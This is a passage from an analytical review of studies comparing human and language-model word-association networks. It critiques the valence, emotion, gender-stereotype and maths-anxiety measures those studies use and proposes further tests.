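The paper's comparison would be between 0.30 and 0.70, a gap of 0.40. But the paths to "forceful" are less pleasant than those to "compassionate" from either gender word. The balanced comparison averages 0.50 for the pairs that go against the stereotype and 0.70 for those that fit it, so D is −0.20.

#### Shuffling the ratings

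One can test whether chance could produce a D of −0.20 by keeping the paths fixed and shuffling the ratings only among words with similar numbers of links. In the example, "mother" can exchange ratings with "fight" but not with "bossy". This restriction is needed because shortest paths tend to run through well-connected words, and if these also tend to be more pleasant, an unrestricted shuffle would misrepresent what chance could produce.

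There are six ways to choose which two of the four ratings in the first column of words belong to the pairs that go against the stereotype, and six ways for the second column, which makes 36 equally likely arrangements. Seven of them, or 19%, give a D of −0.20 or lower, so chance could easily produce the apparently large difference. Four short paths are too few for a convincing result, since only the most extreme arrangement, with a D of −0.35, would fall below the usual 5% threshold.

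In the real networks, researchers would repeat the shuffle thousands of times and count how often D was at least as far from zero as the observed value. Comparisons with randomised networks are common in this field. *Forma mentis networks reconstruct how Italian high schoolers and international STEM experts* (Stella, 2020) used random networks in which each word kept its number of links. *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* used 500 such networks as a baseline for one of its measures.

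Shuffling the ratings, however, breaks up the clusters of pleasant and unpleasant words in the real network, and the paths for different pairs share many words, so this test may underestimate the differences that chance can produce. A useful second test would leave every rating in place and shuffle which adjectives count as female-typed and male-typed, preferably among adjectives of similar valence. If the real division of the adjectives gave a more negative D than nearly all the shuffled divisions, clustering would be unlikely to explain the result.

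#### Thinning the networks

Before comparing people with a model, researchers should make the networks equally sparse. They could keep only the words that occur in both, then delete links from the denser network until both have the same number. Deleting links at random would be simplest, and repeating it many times would show how much the result varies. Deleting the weakest links first would better reflect how Haiku's network differs from the human one, since people give many rare answers that Haiku does not.

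In the toy example, removing one link could eliminate the whole effect, even if every other association stayed the same. Suppose thinning removes the link between "bossy" and "fight". The shortest remaining route from "feminine" to "forceful" might run through "woman" (0.8), "strong" (0.8) and "tough" (0.5), with an average of 0.70. The average for the pairs that go against the stereotype would then rise to 0.70, and D would become zero.

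Two words with a direct link have no words between them to compare, and thinning may leave other pairs with no route at all. If masculine–forceful drops out for either reason, feminine–forceful has to drop out too, to keep the comparison balanced.

The D values of the two networks should then be compared directly, because the claim requires a reliable difference between them. A significant D in the human network and a nonsignificant one in Haiku's would not be enough, since values of −0.06 and −0.05 could fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

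#### Using the model's own ratings

The last step is to repeat the test with ratings from the model. *Cognitive network science reveals bias in GPT-3, ChatGPT, and GPT-4* (2023) did something similar, building networks from the models' own associations and valence estimates. In the toy example, suppose a model rated both "fight" and "bossy" neutral (0.5) and otherwise agreed with people. The average for feminine–forceful would rise from 0.30 to 0.50, and D would shrink from −0.20 to −0.10, so half the effect would have come from people's opinion of the words.

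A model's ratings are still answers to a prompt. Its training text may include published lists of human ratings, and later training may have made it less likely to rate a word for a person as negative. Agreement between the two sets of ratings would make the result more robust, but the model's ratings would not measure its true attitude.

### How to interpret the results

Except for the ratings by models, this test needs little new data. Abramski and colleagues have published the models' answers and the code, along with a procedure for preparing the human answers. The main possibilities are these:

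| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| D is clearly negative for people and close to zero for the models, even after thinning | People's associations contain a negative pattern around broken gender stereotypes that the models' answers lack |
| D is similarly negative for both | The models' answers contain the same pattern, so the paths provide no support for the claim |
| D differs before thinning but not afterwards | The difference came mostly from the number of links |
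| D is within the range of chance for both | The four drawings were probably misleading examples |
| D differs with human ratings but not with each respondent's own | The difference depends on how people and models rate words |

The result in the first row would support the claim most strongly, but even it would not explain why the models' answers lack the pattern. Developers may have trained the models to avoid insults, or the temperature may have been so low that rare but nasty answers did not appear. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could repeat the association task at several temperatures and with pretrained models that have not been further trained as assistants.

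An alternative to comparing paths is to measure how value spreads through the whole network. *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations* does this for moral values, starting from a set of seed words and passing their values along the links of human and model networks. This method uses far more of the data and does not depend on a few hand-picked paths, but it does not show which words connect two concepts.

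None of these results could show whether anyone felt something while answering, or how a person or a model would treat a forceful woman.

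## Do models' word associations carry positive and negative value?

The path drawings covered only four pairs of words, but Abramski and colleagues also used two measures that cover thousands of words. One estimates whether the words associated with a group are mostly pleasant or unpleasant. The other compares how strongly "democrat" and "republican" activate words linked to eight emotions. The models' networks contain clear differences in valence between groups, and for religion the differences are larger than in the human network. If the models' biases had no evaluative side, both measures should be close to zero.

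### How the valence measure works

The primes are five words for religion (christian, muslim, buddhist, jewish and atheist), five for ethnicity (european, african, hispanic, asian and indigenous) and four for sexual orientation (straight, gay, lesbian and bisexual). Abramski and colleagues spread activation from each prime and normalise the results in the same two stages as in the gender test. There is no list of targets. They take every word in the network that has a human valence rating and fit a straight line for each prime:

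rating of a word = a + b × activation of that word from the prime.

The slope, b, is positive if pleasant words tend to receive more activation from the prime than unpleasant ones do. Here is an invented example with two groups and three words:

| Word | Valence rating | Activation from group A | Activation from group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Table | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
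| Cruel | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The slope is about 4 for group A and −4 for group B. The slopes mirror each other because the second stage of normalisation makes the squares in each row add up to 1, so a word that moves closer to one group has to move away from the other. A slope therefore shows only how a group compares with the others in its set. Suppose that before this stage group A passed 4 units of activation to "kind" and 30 to "cruel", while group B passed 3 and 40. Both groups have a much stronger link to "cruel", but normalising the rows gives exactly the values in the table, and group A gets a positive slope. A network could link every religion more strongly to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones, and this measure would still give some religions positive scores.

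To test whether the groups differ, Abramski and colleagues put all the primes for one social identity into a single equation:

rating = a + b₁ × activation from "christian" + b₂ × activation from "muslim" + …

A Wald test then checks the hypothesis that all the slopes are equal. With only two groups, the test statistic would be

(b₁ − b₂)² / variance of (b₁ − b₂),

which is large when the slopes differ by much more than their uncertainty. The effect size from this test is the paper's measure of valence bias.

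With thousands of words, even a small difference between slopes can be statistically significant. The words are also not independent. If a network gains one strong link between "buddhist" and "peace", activation also rises for "calm", "love" and other words near "peace", and each counts as separate evidence in the test. So the order of the groups is more informative than the significance levels.

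### Groups with high and low valence

These are the main results:

| Social identity | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Significant differences: "buddhist" and "christian" positive, "muslim" and "atheist" negative, "jewish" neutral | Larger differences than in people: "muslim" higher and "buddhist" lower than in the human network |
| Ethnicity | Differences at least as large as in the models: "european" highest, "african" lowest | Significant differences: "african" low in all three models, "european" not the highest |
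| Sexual orientation | Almost no difference | Differences in all three models: in Llama3, "gay" and "lesbian" high and "bisexual" low |

In Mistral and Llama3, "muslim" scores even higher than "christian", whereas people rate "christian" higher. Haiku also scores "muslim" higher than people do, but not higher than "christian". People and models agree most clearly on the low score for "african".

As with the résumé names in the word embedding, a low score need not reflect contempt. People may link "african" with low-rated words such as "slavery", "famine" and "poverty" because of what Africans have suffered. Ambiguous words also make the scores harder to interpret. "Gay" once commonly meant cheerful, and "straight" describes lines and hair as well as people. The human scores for sexual orientation may therefore show almost no difference partly because pleasant and unpleasant associations cancel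 out, rather than because the associations are neutral.

Even with these qualifications, the results don't fit well with a sharp contrast between evaluative people and structural models. Abramski and colleagues base that contrast on the negative words along a few paths through the human network. If unpleasant associations are evidence of an evaluative component in people, the valence measure, which uses far more of each network, provides the same kind of evidence for the models, and for religion and sexual orientation it provides more for the models than for people. The contrast can hold only if it is about something neither measure captures, such as feeling or a tendency to treat people differently.

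### Words for emotions, and a choice of normalisation

The emotion measure seems at first to come closer to feeling. It uses a lexicon of words that, according to human judges, evoke anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or trust, with nearly 1,000 words for each emotion. For every word, Abramski and colleagues subtract the activation it receives from "republican" from the activation it receives from "democrat". A Wilcoxon test, as in the gender measure, then shows which party has the stronger link to each emotion. The table gives that party for the negative emotions and for trust:

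| Network | Anger, disgust, fear and sadness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| People | Republicans | Democrats |
| Mistral | Republicans | Republicans |
| Llama3 | Democrats | Republicans |
| Haiku | Republicans for fear, no significant difference for the others | Republicans |

Llama3's results are the opposite of people's for all eight emotions. In Mistral, all eight emotions are stronger for Republicans, although not every difference is significant. People show the largest differences for negative emotions. Haiku is the most neutral overall.

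These results depend on how activation is normalised. For gender and valence, Abramski and colleagues used the L2 norm, which divides each number by the square root of the sum of squares. For emotions, they used the L1 norm, which divides by the plain sum. With the L2 norm, all eight emotions pointed to the same party within each network. In the human network, emotions as different as joy, trust, anger and disgust all pointed to the Republicans.

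An invented example shows how the norm can change the answer. Suppose each prime divides 100 units of activation among four words:

| Word | From "democrat" | From "republican" |
|---|---|---|
| Party | 70 | 40 |
| Senate | 10 | 36 |
| Joy | 12 | 10 |
| Anger | 8 | 14 |

The L1 norm divides both columns by 100, so the comparison doesn't change. "Joy" is closer to "democrat" (0.12 against 0.10) and "anger" to "republican" (0.14 against 0.08). The L2 norm divides the first column by 72.2 and the second by 56.5, because squaring gives extra weight to the 70 units that "democrat" passes to "party". "Joy" is now slightly closer to "republican" (0.18 against 0.17), and "anger" is still closer to "republican" (0.25 against 0.11). The second stage of normalisation, across rows, can't change which of two numbers is larger. One party may therefore appear more emotional in every respect simply because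 the other party's activation is concentrated on fewer words. This could explain the uniform results that Abramski and colleagues obtained with the L2 norm.

They give a different reason for preferring L1, which is that its results better fit the psychologist Robert Plutchik's theory of emotions. Joy and sadness are opposites in that theory, so they expected the two to attach to different parties and considered it odd that people should feel both more strongly about Republicans.

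This is a weak reason, because researchers who choose a method for producing opposite emotions for opposite parties can't then treat that pattern as a finding. The uniform pattern isn't especially odd, either. The human network combines answers from supporters and opponents, and a party that provokes more reactions of every kind could have stronger links to both joy and sadness. In Mistral, all eight emotions still point to Republicans with the L1 norm, so the switch did not remove the pattern that prompted it.

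A better argument for L1 does not depend on the results. Every prime in a network starts with the same amount of activation and none of it disappears, so dividing by the total favours neither party. L1 may well have been the right choice, but the results still change with the norm, which is a reason to trust them less than those for gender and valence, where both norms led to the same patterns.

This measure supports the claim about affect more than the other does. People's associations with the two parties differ most in words for negative emotions, while Haiku's hardly differ. Llama3's results fit the claim less well because they completely reverse the human pattern, and a network without emotional content should give results close to zero. The word "republican" may also mean someone who wants to abolish the monarchy to a person in Britain or Australia, and *Comparing Moral Values in Western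 English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations* reports that only about half of the participants who supplied the human answers were from the United States.

Above all, an emotional word is no proof of emotion here either: someone may answer "republican" with "war" because of the American Civil War.

### Are models' associations more neutral than people's?

If people's associations had an emotional charge that models' associations lacked, models should give more neutral answers to emotional words. A small study in Slovene found the reverse. Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, took 1,000 cue words that people had already answered and selected the 20 with the highest valence and the 20 with the lowest. The positive cues included the Slovene words for "freedom", "winner" and "mother", and the negative ones "death", "pain" and "betray". They asked three models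 what each word reminded them of and requested three associations. One of the models, GaMS, had extra training on Slovene text. A Slovene lexicon supplied the valence of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Respondent | Answers to positive cues | Answers to negative cues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| GaMS | 0.71 | 0.25 |

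The gap between answers to positive and negative cues is 0.36 for people and 0.46 to 0.49 for the models. All three models gave more negative answers to negative cues than people did, and two of them also gave more positive answers to positive cues.

Vintar and Javoršek suggest that antonyms may be responsible. People often answer a word with its opposite, such as "death" with "life", and the opposite usually has the opposite valence. The models almost never did this. A rough calculation shows how many antonyms the explanation would need. Suppose that people's other answers were as extreme as Llama's, and that the antonym of a negative cue has an average valence of 0.78. If p is the share of antonyms among people's answers to negative cues, then

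0.29 + p × (0.78 − 0.29) = 0.37,

which gives a p of about 16%. The same reasoning for positive cues gives about 10%.

Those shares are plausible for some words, but many of the cues have no opposite that differs in pleasantness. The natural opposite of "mother" is "father", which is also pleasant. People also gave more idiosyncratic answers, such as "rainy meadow" for "death", which may also have moved their average towards the middle. Vintar and Javoršek did not test the antonym explanation, although removing the antonyms and recalculating the averages would be a simple test. A person who answers "death" with "life" rather than "grave" doesn't necessarily think better of death, so if the difference disappeared without the antonyms, the models' answers would be more extreme only because of how they respond to the task.

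Vintar and Javoršek say that 40 cues are too few for general conclusions, and their study did not examine bias against groups. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that models' associations are emotionally flat.

A larger comparison found a modest human advantage. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used the same human and machine answers as Abramski and colleagues to predict the valence of 8,725 words. They represented each word by the answers it drew, giving more weight to answers that occurred with it more often than chance would predict. For each word, they found the k other words with the most similar answers and averaged their human ratings:

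predicted valence of a word = sum of its k neighbours' ratings / k.

"Funeral" and "coffin", for example, probably both draw "death", so the low rating of one helps to predict the low rating of the other. The word's own rating plays no part in its prediction. Zhang and Ma tried different values of k and kept the best one for each set of answers. They did the same for concreteness, which is how directly people can experience something through the senses, using 10,662 words. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual ratings:

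| Source of the associations | Valence | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.859 | 0.863 |
| Mistral | 0.813 | 0.821 |
| Haiku | 0.795 | 0.833 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.770 | 0.776 |

Even the weakest valence correlation, 0.770, corresponds to about 59% of the variation in human ratings, so the models' answers contain a lot of information about which words people regard as good and bad.

People's associations predicted valence significantly better than any model's, but they also predicted concreteness better, and for two of the models the two gaps were nearly the same size. Mistral trailed people by about 0.05 on valence and 0.04 on concreteness, and Llama by 0.09 on both. These two models' associations seem to be less informative in general, perhaps because their answers are less varied, rather than missing an evaluative ingredient that people's associations have.

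Haiku is the exception, with a gap of 0.06 for valence and 0.03 for concreteness. Valence may really be weaker in Haiku's associations. If so, Haiku was an unfortunate choice as the only model in the path drawings, because a weakness specific to Haiku would look like a property of language models in general.

### Moral value and emotional intensity

Value includes more than pleasantness. People can regard something as pleasant but wrong, or as unpleasant but admirable. *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations* tests whether moral value also spreads through a model's associations. Its researchers collected a fresh set of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and set the temperature at 2.1, which brought the variety and consistency of the answers close to those of people. They started with 626 words from a moral dictionary, scored from −1 for vice to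 +1 for virtue on five dimensions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. At each step, every word's score became a mixture of its neighbours' scores and its own starting score:

new scores = α × scores passed on by neighbours + (1 − α) × starting scores.

A higher α makes moral value spread further through the network. The researchers subtracted the starting scores from the resulting scores so that the seed words would not give the method an unfair advantage. They then compared the results with moral ratings from a separate crowdsourced dictionary. The overall correlation was 0.28 for the human network and 0.29 for Llama's. Both correlations are low, but Llama's network matched the ratings about as well as the human one did.

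The two networks differed more in their most negative words. These included "vomit", "dirty" and "pain" in the human network, and "prejudice", "discrimination" and "dishonest" in Llama's. The study attributes the human pattern to physical and emotional experience, and Llama's to written discussion of social problems. That interpretation is reasonable and fits the idea that disgust has a more direct role in people's associations.

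The study also reports that human associations with morally negative words are more emotional than Llama's. Across all five dimensions, 66% of people's responses counted as emotional, compared with 55% of Llama's. This is weak evidence for the claim about affect, because the study defines "emotional" poorly. A response counted as emotional if it appeared in a lexicon of more than 13,000 words rated for arousal, or how calm or excited they make people feel. The lexicon includes words that make people feel relaxed or sleepy, so the percentages partly measure how many responses happened to be in the list.

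Average arousal is more informative, and it differed only slightly between people (3.30) and Llama (3.17). For words related to authority, Llama's responses had higher arousal than people's (4.10 against 3.78). Human associations may be somewhat more intense overall, but the difference is one of degree and depends on the subject.

### Positive language in longer texts

Associations are only one kind of output, and models can have a very different tone in longer texts. De Duro, Franchino and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive networks identify AI biases on societal issues in Large Language Models*, collected 33,000 texts in English and Italian on climate change, global warming and health misinformation. They asked seven models what they thought about each topic, told them to answer according to their "inner beliefs", and requested long replies. For each text and emotion, they calculated

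z = (number of words for the emotion − average number in random word lists) / standard deviation in those lists.

A value above 1.96 counted as a significant presence of the emotion, and one below −1.96 as a significant lack.

Trust and anticipation were the most common emotions. On the climate topics, at least a fifth of each model's texts had significantly more trust words than expected. Words for sadness, anger and disgust were often scarce, and more than half of the English texts by Haiku and GPT-3.5 had significantly fewer of them than expected. In the texts on health misinformation, positive words were linked to each other more often than in networks where the words' valence was shuffled, especially in GPT-4o.

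It is hard to tell how unusual this is, because De Duro and colleagues compared the texts with random words from an emotion lexicon, not with human writing on the same subjects. An encyclopedia article or a government leaflet might also contain many words for trust and few for disgust.

The models in the Slovene study gave bleaker associations with negative words than people did, while the models in this study wrote hopefully about grave problems. The studies used different tasks and mostly different models, but a model can write optimistically and still have very negative associations. Researchers therefore can't rely on the tone of a model's prose to tell whether it has stored a negative view of something.

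### Does assistant training explain reversed or exaggerated valence?

Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected some of the models' biases and reversed them. If so, people's judgements about good and bad replies have also helped shape the valence of words for groups, which further weakens the argument from co-occurrence.

The direction of the reversals fits this explanation. Words for Muslims and gay people have higher scores in some models than in people, and developers have obvious reasons to discourage hostile language about these groups. *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, which used its own answers and a different method, similarly found much more positive moral scores for words including "immigrant" and "homosexual" in Llama's network than in the human one. De Duro and colleagues also found more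 trust and anticipation, and less anger and disgust, in texts by Llama 3.1 than in those by the older Llama 3. They tentatively link this to more sophisticated fine-tuning, but the two versions may differ in other respects.

The low score for "african" is harder to explain, since developers have equally good reasons to discourage racism. The explanation could still hold if training removes insults but leaves words for poverty and disease, which may account for much of that score. The lower score for "buddhist" is easier to explain. Developers probably didn't train the models to portray Buddhists less favorably, but slopes are relative, so a rise for "muslim" can lower the others.

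Other explanations don't involve assistant training. Some people may think of news about terrorism when they read "muslim", while a model that has learned from encyclopedias and religious texts may be more likely to produce "prayer" or "faith". A low temperature could have the same effect by removing rare unpleasant answers from the network. Low temperature could explain the results for religion, but it can't fully explain those for "immigrant" and "homosexual", because the study that found more positive scores for them in Llama used a high temperature.

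Assistant training is an even less obvious explanation for exaggerated valence. The Slovene study found that models' answers to words such as "death" and "pain" were more negative than people's, but training that simply made models more positive should have made these answers milder. Training might still exaggerate valence indirectly, by making a model favour the most typical answers. If most people associate "death" with something sad and a few with something neutral or funny, a model that gives only the typical answers will be more negative on average than people are.

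The most direct test would compare a pretrained model with the assistant its developer made from it. Zhang and Ma propose such a comparison to explain why models make fewer reasoning errors than people, and the same design would work for valence. Meta and Mistral publish both versions of some of their models. A pretrained model may not follow instructions to give associations, but researchers could show it a list of cues with typical answers and let it continue the list. They should give the assistant the same list, so that differences in prompt format don't affect the results, and choose temperatures that make the two sets of answers equally varied.

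Researchers could then subtract the slope for "christian" from the slope for "muslim" in each network. The difference is negative in people and positive in Llama3's assistant. If it were negative in the pretrained model, later training would be the likely cause of the reversal, but if it were already positive, the cause would be the text or the method. Researchers could also check words that developers have no special reason to protect, such as "plumber" or "banker". If training made their associations more pleasant by the same amount, the change would be in the model's general tone and not specific to particular groups.

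Both versions should also rate the valence of the words they produce. Training might make the assistant rate the same words as less negative while leaving the model's associations unchanged, and that difference wouldn't show up in human ratings.

Researchers could not tell which part of the training mattered by comparing two finished models. They would have to train two assistants from the same pretrained model in the same way, except that one would see no examples about religion or sexuality. If only the assistant that saw those examples reversed the human order, the examples would be the cause.

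## Are feeling, knowledge and bias linked only in people?

Models' associations distinguish good things from bad ones nearly as well as people's do, so human and model bias may differ in what the associations are connected to. Someone who is often anxious may think of anxiety in many contexts. People can also correct a first association with another kind of knowledge, for instance by remembering that a surgeon is any doctor who operates. Two studies co-written by Massimo Stella of the University of Trento report such connections in people but not in language models.

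### Maths anxiety in real and simulated students

Language models' negative associations with mathematics have been known since at least 2023. In *Cognitive network science reveals bias in GPT-3, ChatGPT, and GPT-4*, Abramski, Citraro and colleagues (2023) asked three OpenAI models for associations and for ratings from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). GPT-3 rated maths 1.8 on average, the same as a group of high-school students, and ChatGPT rated it 2.0. GPT-4 rated it 3.3, which counted as neutral. The proportion of negative words among those linked to "math" fell from 61% in GPT-3 to 10% in GPT-4. The study pooled each model's answers and did not measure anxiety separately.

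In November 2025, Luciana Ciringione and colleagues added such a measure in *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students*. They analysed data from 70 psychology students in one experiment and 57 in another, which used different cues. Each student gave up to three associations to each of about 40 cue words, including "mathematics" and "anxiety", and rated all the cues and associations. They also completed a 23-item questionnaire about how anxious they felt in situations such as taking a maths exam, adding up change or watching someone solve an algebra problem.

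Ciringione and colleagues then built a separate network for each student, linking each cue to the student's answers. If a student gives three different answers to "anxiety", the word has three links, and it can gain another from each other cue, such as "exam", that the student answers with "anxiety". The number of links therefore partly measures how many things make the student think of anxiety. The researchers scored each word's valence as −1, 0 or 1 by comparing its rating with the student's other ratings.

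A regression estimated how well these features predicted the questionnaire score:

anxiety score = a + b₁ × links of "anxiety" + b₂ × links of "maths" + b₃ × valence of "anxiety" + b₄ × valence of "maths".

Some versions left out the links of "maths" because this gave a better balance between fit and simplicity.

For comparison, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each simulated 300 students, using the cues from the experiment with 70 students. The prompts gave each simulated student a gender, age, level of education and socioeconomic background, and asked for original answers that fitted this profile. These are the coefficients for total maths anxiety, with an asterisk for statistical significance:

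| Group | Links of "anxiety" | Links of "maths" | Valence of "anxiety" | Valence of "maths" | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 students | 0.542* | −0.177 | 0.104 | −0.106 | 23.8% |
| 57 students | 0.642* | left out | −0.040 | −0.052 | 34.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.012 | −0.104* | 0.046 | −0.008 | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.096* | left out | −0.053 | −0.099* | 7.2% |

In both groups of real students, those with more links to "anxiety" scored higher on the whole questionnaire and on each of its three parts. The result is believable, but it may not be specific to maths. A generally anxious student might think of anxiety in many contexts and also dread exams, and the regression did not include general anxiety.

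The ratings predicted much less. Neither word's valence significantly predicted total anxiety in either group, although the abstract lists both among the predictors. A negative rating of "maths" predicted only anxiety about being tested, and only among the 57 students. Among the 70, those who rated "anxiety" more positively were more anxious about watching other people do maths, which is hard to explain and did not recur in the other group.

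GPT-3.5 did not reproduce the human pattern. Its more anxious simulated students had fewer links to "maths", and the number of links to "anxiety" made no clear difference. GPT-4o came closer, since more links to "anxiety" and a more negative rating of "maths" both predicted higher anxiety scores. For anxiety about watching others, the regression explained 15.4% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores, compared with 18.5% and 13.1% in the two groups of human students.

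The items about watching others may also be the most trustworthy part of the questionnaire. In *A Network Psychometric Analysis of Math Anxiety Factors in Italian Psychology Students*, Franchino, Ciringione and colleagues (2025) found that the original division into three parts did not fit Italian students' answers, and that only those items formed a stable group.

Ciringione and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the link between anxiety and associations does not appear in the simulations. That is fair for GPT-3.5 but too strong for GPT-4o. When they pooled the answers within the high-anxiety and low-anxiety halves, real students in both halves treated "maths" as negative, while GPT-4o's simulated students did so only in the high-anxiety half. In this respect, GPT-4o's evaluation of maths followed its anxiety scores more closely than people's did.

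### Missing feeling or missing variety?

The simulated students were much more alike than the real ones:

| Group | Average anxiety score | Standard deviation of scores | Standard deviation of links to "anxiety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 students | 48.8 | 13.2 | 1.91 |
| 57 students | 51.8 | 16.8 | 2.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.4 | 5.5 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 62.2 | 8.9 | 0.54 |

A real relationship can be hard to detect in data that vary little. Height predicts weight in the general population, but it would predict little among people who were all between 170 and 172 centimetres tall. The share of variation that the regressions explain is therefore a poor basis for comparing people with models.

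The regression coefficients aren't much better. Ciringione and colleagues call their variables standardised, which would normally mean that each has an average of zero and that the intercept, a, is also zero. In the regressions for total anxiety, however, a ranges from 0.25 to 0.57, so the coefficients are probably not in standard deviations, and their sizes may not be comparable between groups.

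A fairer comparison is how many points the anxiety score rises with each additional link:

points per link = correlation × standard deviation of scores / standard deviation of links.

The correlations between total anxiety and the number of links to "anxiety" were 0.42 and 0.58 in the real students and 0.13 in the students GPT-4o simulated. Each additional link went with 2.9 and 3.4 more points of total anxiety in the real students and 2.1 more in GPT-4o's. With 300 simulated students, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's figure runs from about 0.3 to 4, which includes both human values. The relationship could therefore look weaker in GPT-4o mostly because its simulated students differed so little from one another. This explanation doesn't apply to GPT-3.5, which showed no significant correlation between the two.

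The variety is low because the profiles specified age and social background but not how the student felt about maths. A real student brings the same anxiety to the questionnaire and the association task, whereas the profile contains little that would make the model's answers to the two consistent. The 300 simulated students are also 300 runs of one model. If researchers tested a single anxious student 300 times, the scores and associations might vary only slightly and have almost no correlation, even though the student really was anxious.

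Researchers could usefully add anxiety to the profiles by telling some simulated students that they dread maths and others that they enjoy it, then check whether the number of links to "anxiety" changes. A change would show that the model can reproduce how anxious people tend to associate words, which it could have learned from text without feeling anything. Because the relationship can appear without feeling, and low variety can hide it where feeling exists, this design can't show whether a model has affect.

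A larger study has the same limitation. *Cognitive networks reconstruct mindsets about STEM subjects and educational contexts* compared 316 psychology students with as many simulated by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It measured how far the words linked to "mathematics" overlap with those linked to "anxiety":

overlap = words linked to both / words linked to at least one.

The overlap was 0.13 in students with high maths anxiety and between 0.02 and 0.04 in those with low anxiety. Given how many links the two words had, these figures correspond to roughly 50 shared words compared with 8 to 16. The two human networks were almost equal in size, so this is good evidence that anxious people connect the two ideas more closely.

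In the simulated students, the overlap was below 0.02. However, the profiles again did not mention anxiety, so the split between high and low scorers may reflect little more than random variation. The simulated high-anxiety network also had only a fifth as many links as the human one, which left fewer chances for words to overlap.

Both studies concern a school subject. To apply their method to prejudice, researchers would need to measure each person's fear or dislike of a group separately and then look for its traces in that person's associations.

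### Associations, definitions and categories

In April 2026, Abramski and colleagues studied whether bias is connected to types of knowledge. Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking, called System 1, from slow, deliberate thinking, called System 2, and attribute implicit bias mainly to System 1. Abramski and colleagues expected less bias in definitions and categories than in free associations, because "doctor" may bring a man to mind even though a doctor is not by definition a man.

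To test this, they built three networks, which they call layers, for people, Mistral and Llama3:

| Layer | Words linked to "doctor" | Source for people | Source for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associations | First words that come to mind, such as "hospital" | Small World of Words | The same task |
| Definitions | Words in its definition, such as "licensed" and "medicine" | WordNet | Prompts for definitions |
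| Categories | Synonyms, opposites, and broader or narrower terms, such as "physician" and "neurologist" | WordNet | Prompts for each relation |

They then tested whether the layers contained different information, using a general method for networks with several kinds of link. The method measures the entropy of each layer, which is roughly how complex its pattern of links is. It then calculates

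q = 1 − average entropy of the layers / entropy of all the layers combined.

The method merges the two most similar layers and calculates q again. The best arrangement is the one with the highest q. Suppose three layers have entropies of 10, 10 and 7, and the combined network has an entropy of 12. The average is 9, so q is 0.25. If the two layers with an entropy of 10 have nearly the same links, merging them produces a layer with an entropy of about 10. The average falls to 8.5 and q rises to 0.29, so the method keeps them merged. If their links are very different, the merged layer might have an entropy of 11.5. The average would then be 9.25 and q would fall to 0.23, so the layers would stay separate.

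Keeping all three layers separate gave the best result for people, while merging associations with categories gave the best result for both models. Abramski and colleagues suggest that the models lack some of the knowledge of categories that people have. When asked for opposites, the models often gave associations instead, such as "table" for "chair", which has no opposite.

### Bias in each layer

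Abramski and colleagues next measured gender stereotypes in each layer by spreading activation from the same ten gender words as in 2025. The 172 target words covered character traits, home and career, art and science, and professions. In the human data, bias was strongest in free associations for all four topics and much weaker in definitions and categories. Neither model showed a steady pattern, and bias could be strong for one topic and reversed for another within the same layer.

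Some reversals affected whole topics. In Llama3's definitions, both female-typed and male-typed professions were closer to the female words, while both types of trait were closer to the male words. Judging by the direction of the effects it reports, the paper's discussion has this the wrong way round. In the human category layer, both female-typed words, such as "nurse", and male-typed words were closer to the male words. Abramski and colleagues suggest that this is because WordNet includes the old use of "man" for all people.

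A general lean towards one gender is different from a stereotype. As a rough approximation,

effect for male-typed words = stereotype + lean towards men,

effect for female-typed words = stereotype − lean towards men.

Half the sum of the two effects is then the stereotype, and half the difference is the lean. For example, if the effects were 0.1 for male-typed words and −0.3 for female-typed ones, the stereotype would be −0.1 and the lean 0.2. The real effects depend on ranks and don't add up this exactly, but separating the stereotype from the lean could show whether the models' stereotypes vary as erratically as they appear to or whether changes in the lean hide a steadier pattern. It would also avoid treating the human category layer as neutral when it favours men throughout.

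### The trouble with WordNet

The larger problem is that the "human" layers come from different people doing different tasks. Members of the public gave the free associations, while experts compiled WordNet. The experts could take time to decide what belongs in a definition, and could leave a relation blank where none exists. *Cognitive networks reconstruct mindsets about STEM subjects and educational contexts*, which Stella also co-authored, likewise distinguishes WordNet's curated relations from words that people recall.

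The models' layers, by contrast, each came from a single small model answering different prompts. Even if ordinary people's knowledge were organised exactly like Mistral's, the layers for people would probably still differ more from one another, because one came from a crowd and the other two from a reference work. Many people asked for the opposite of "chair" might also answer "table", especially if the question implied that "chair" had an opposite.

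This affects the results on bias even more. Dictionary writers try to include only what defines a word, so WordNet may contain few stereotypes because it was edited well. That doesn't show that the people who associated "nurse" with "woman" can draw on less-biased knowledge when they think carefully. Abramski and colleagues suggest that such knowledge helps people regulate bias, but they did not observe anyone doing so. The maths anxiety study is stronger here because it measured feelings and associations in the same people.

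Some of the fall in the human data might also be due to differences in the number of links, because the bias measure could behave differently in a sparse network. The human layers average 26 links per word for associations, 10 for definitions and 6 for categories, whereas Mistral's average 20, 18 and 18.

Researchers could partly test the confound without collecting new data by swapping layers. They could combine Mistral's associations with WordNet's categories and repeat the merging test. If the layers now stayed separate, the original result would reflect how Mistral answered questions about categories more than it reflected Mistral's associations. They could also combine people's associations with Mistral's categories. If those layers merged, merging would not be unique to Mistral's associations.

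A full test would ask ordinary people for definitions and categories, giving them the same instructions as the models, including permission to leave an answer blank. It should also include more capable models, since poor answers from such small models may reflect difficulty with the task.

### Two meanings of "structure"

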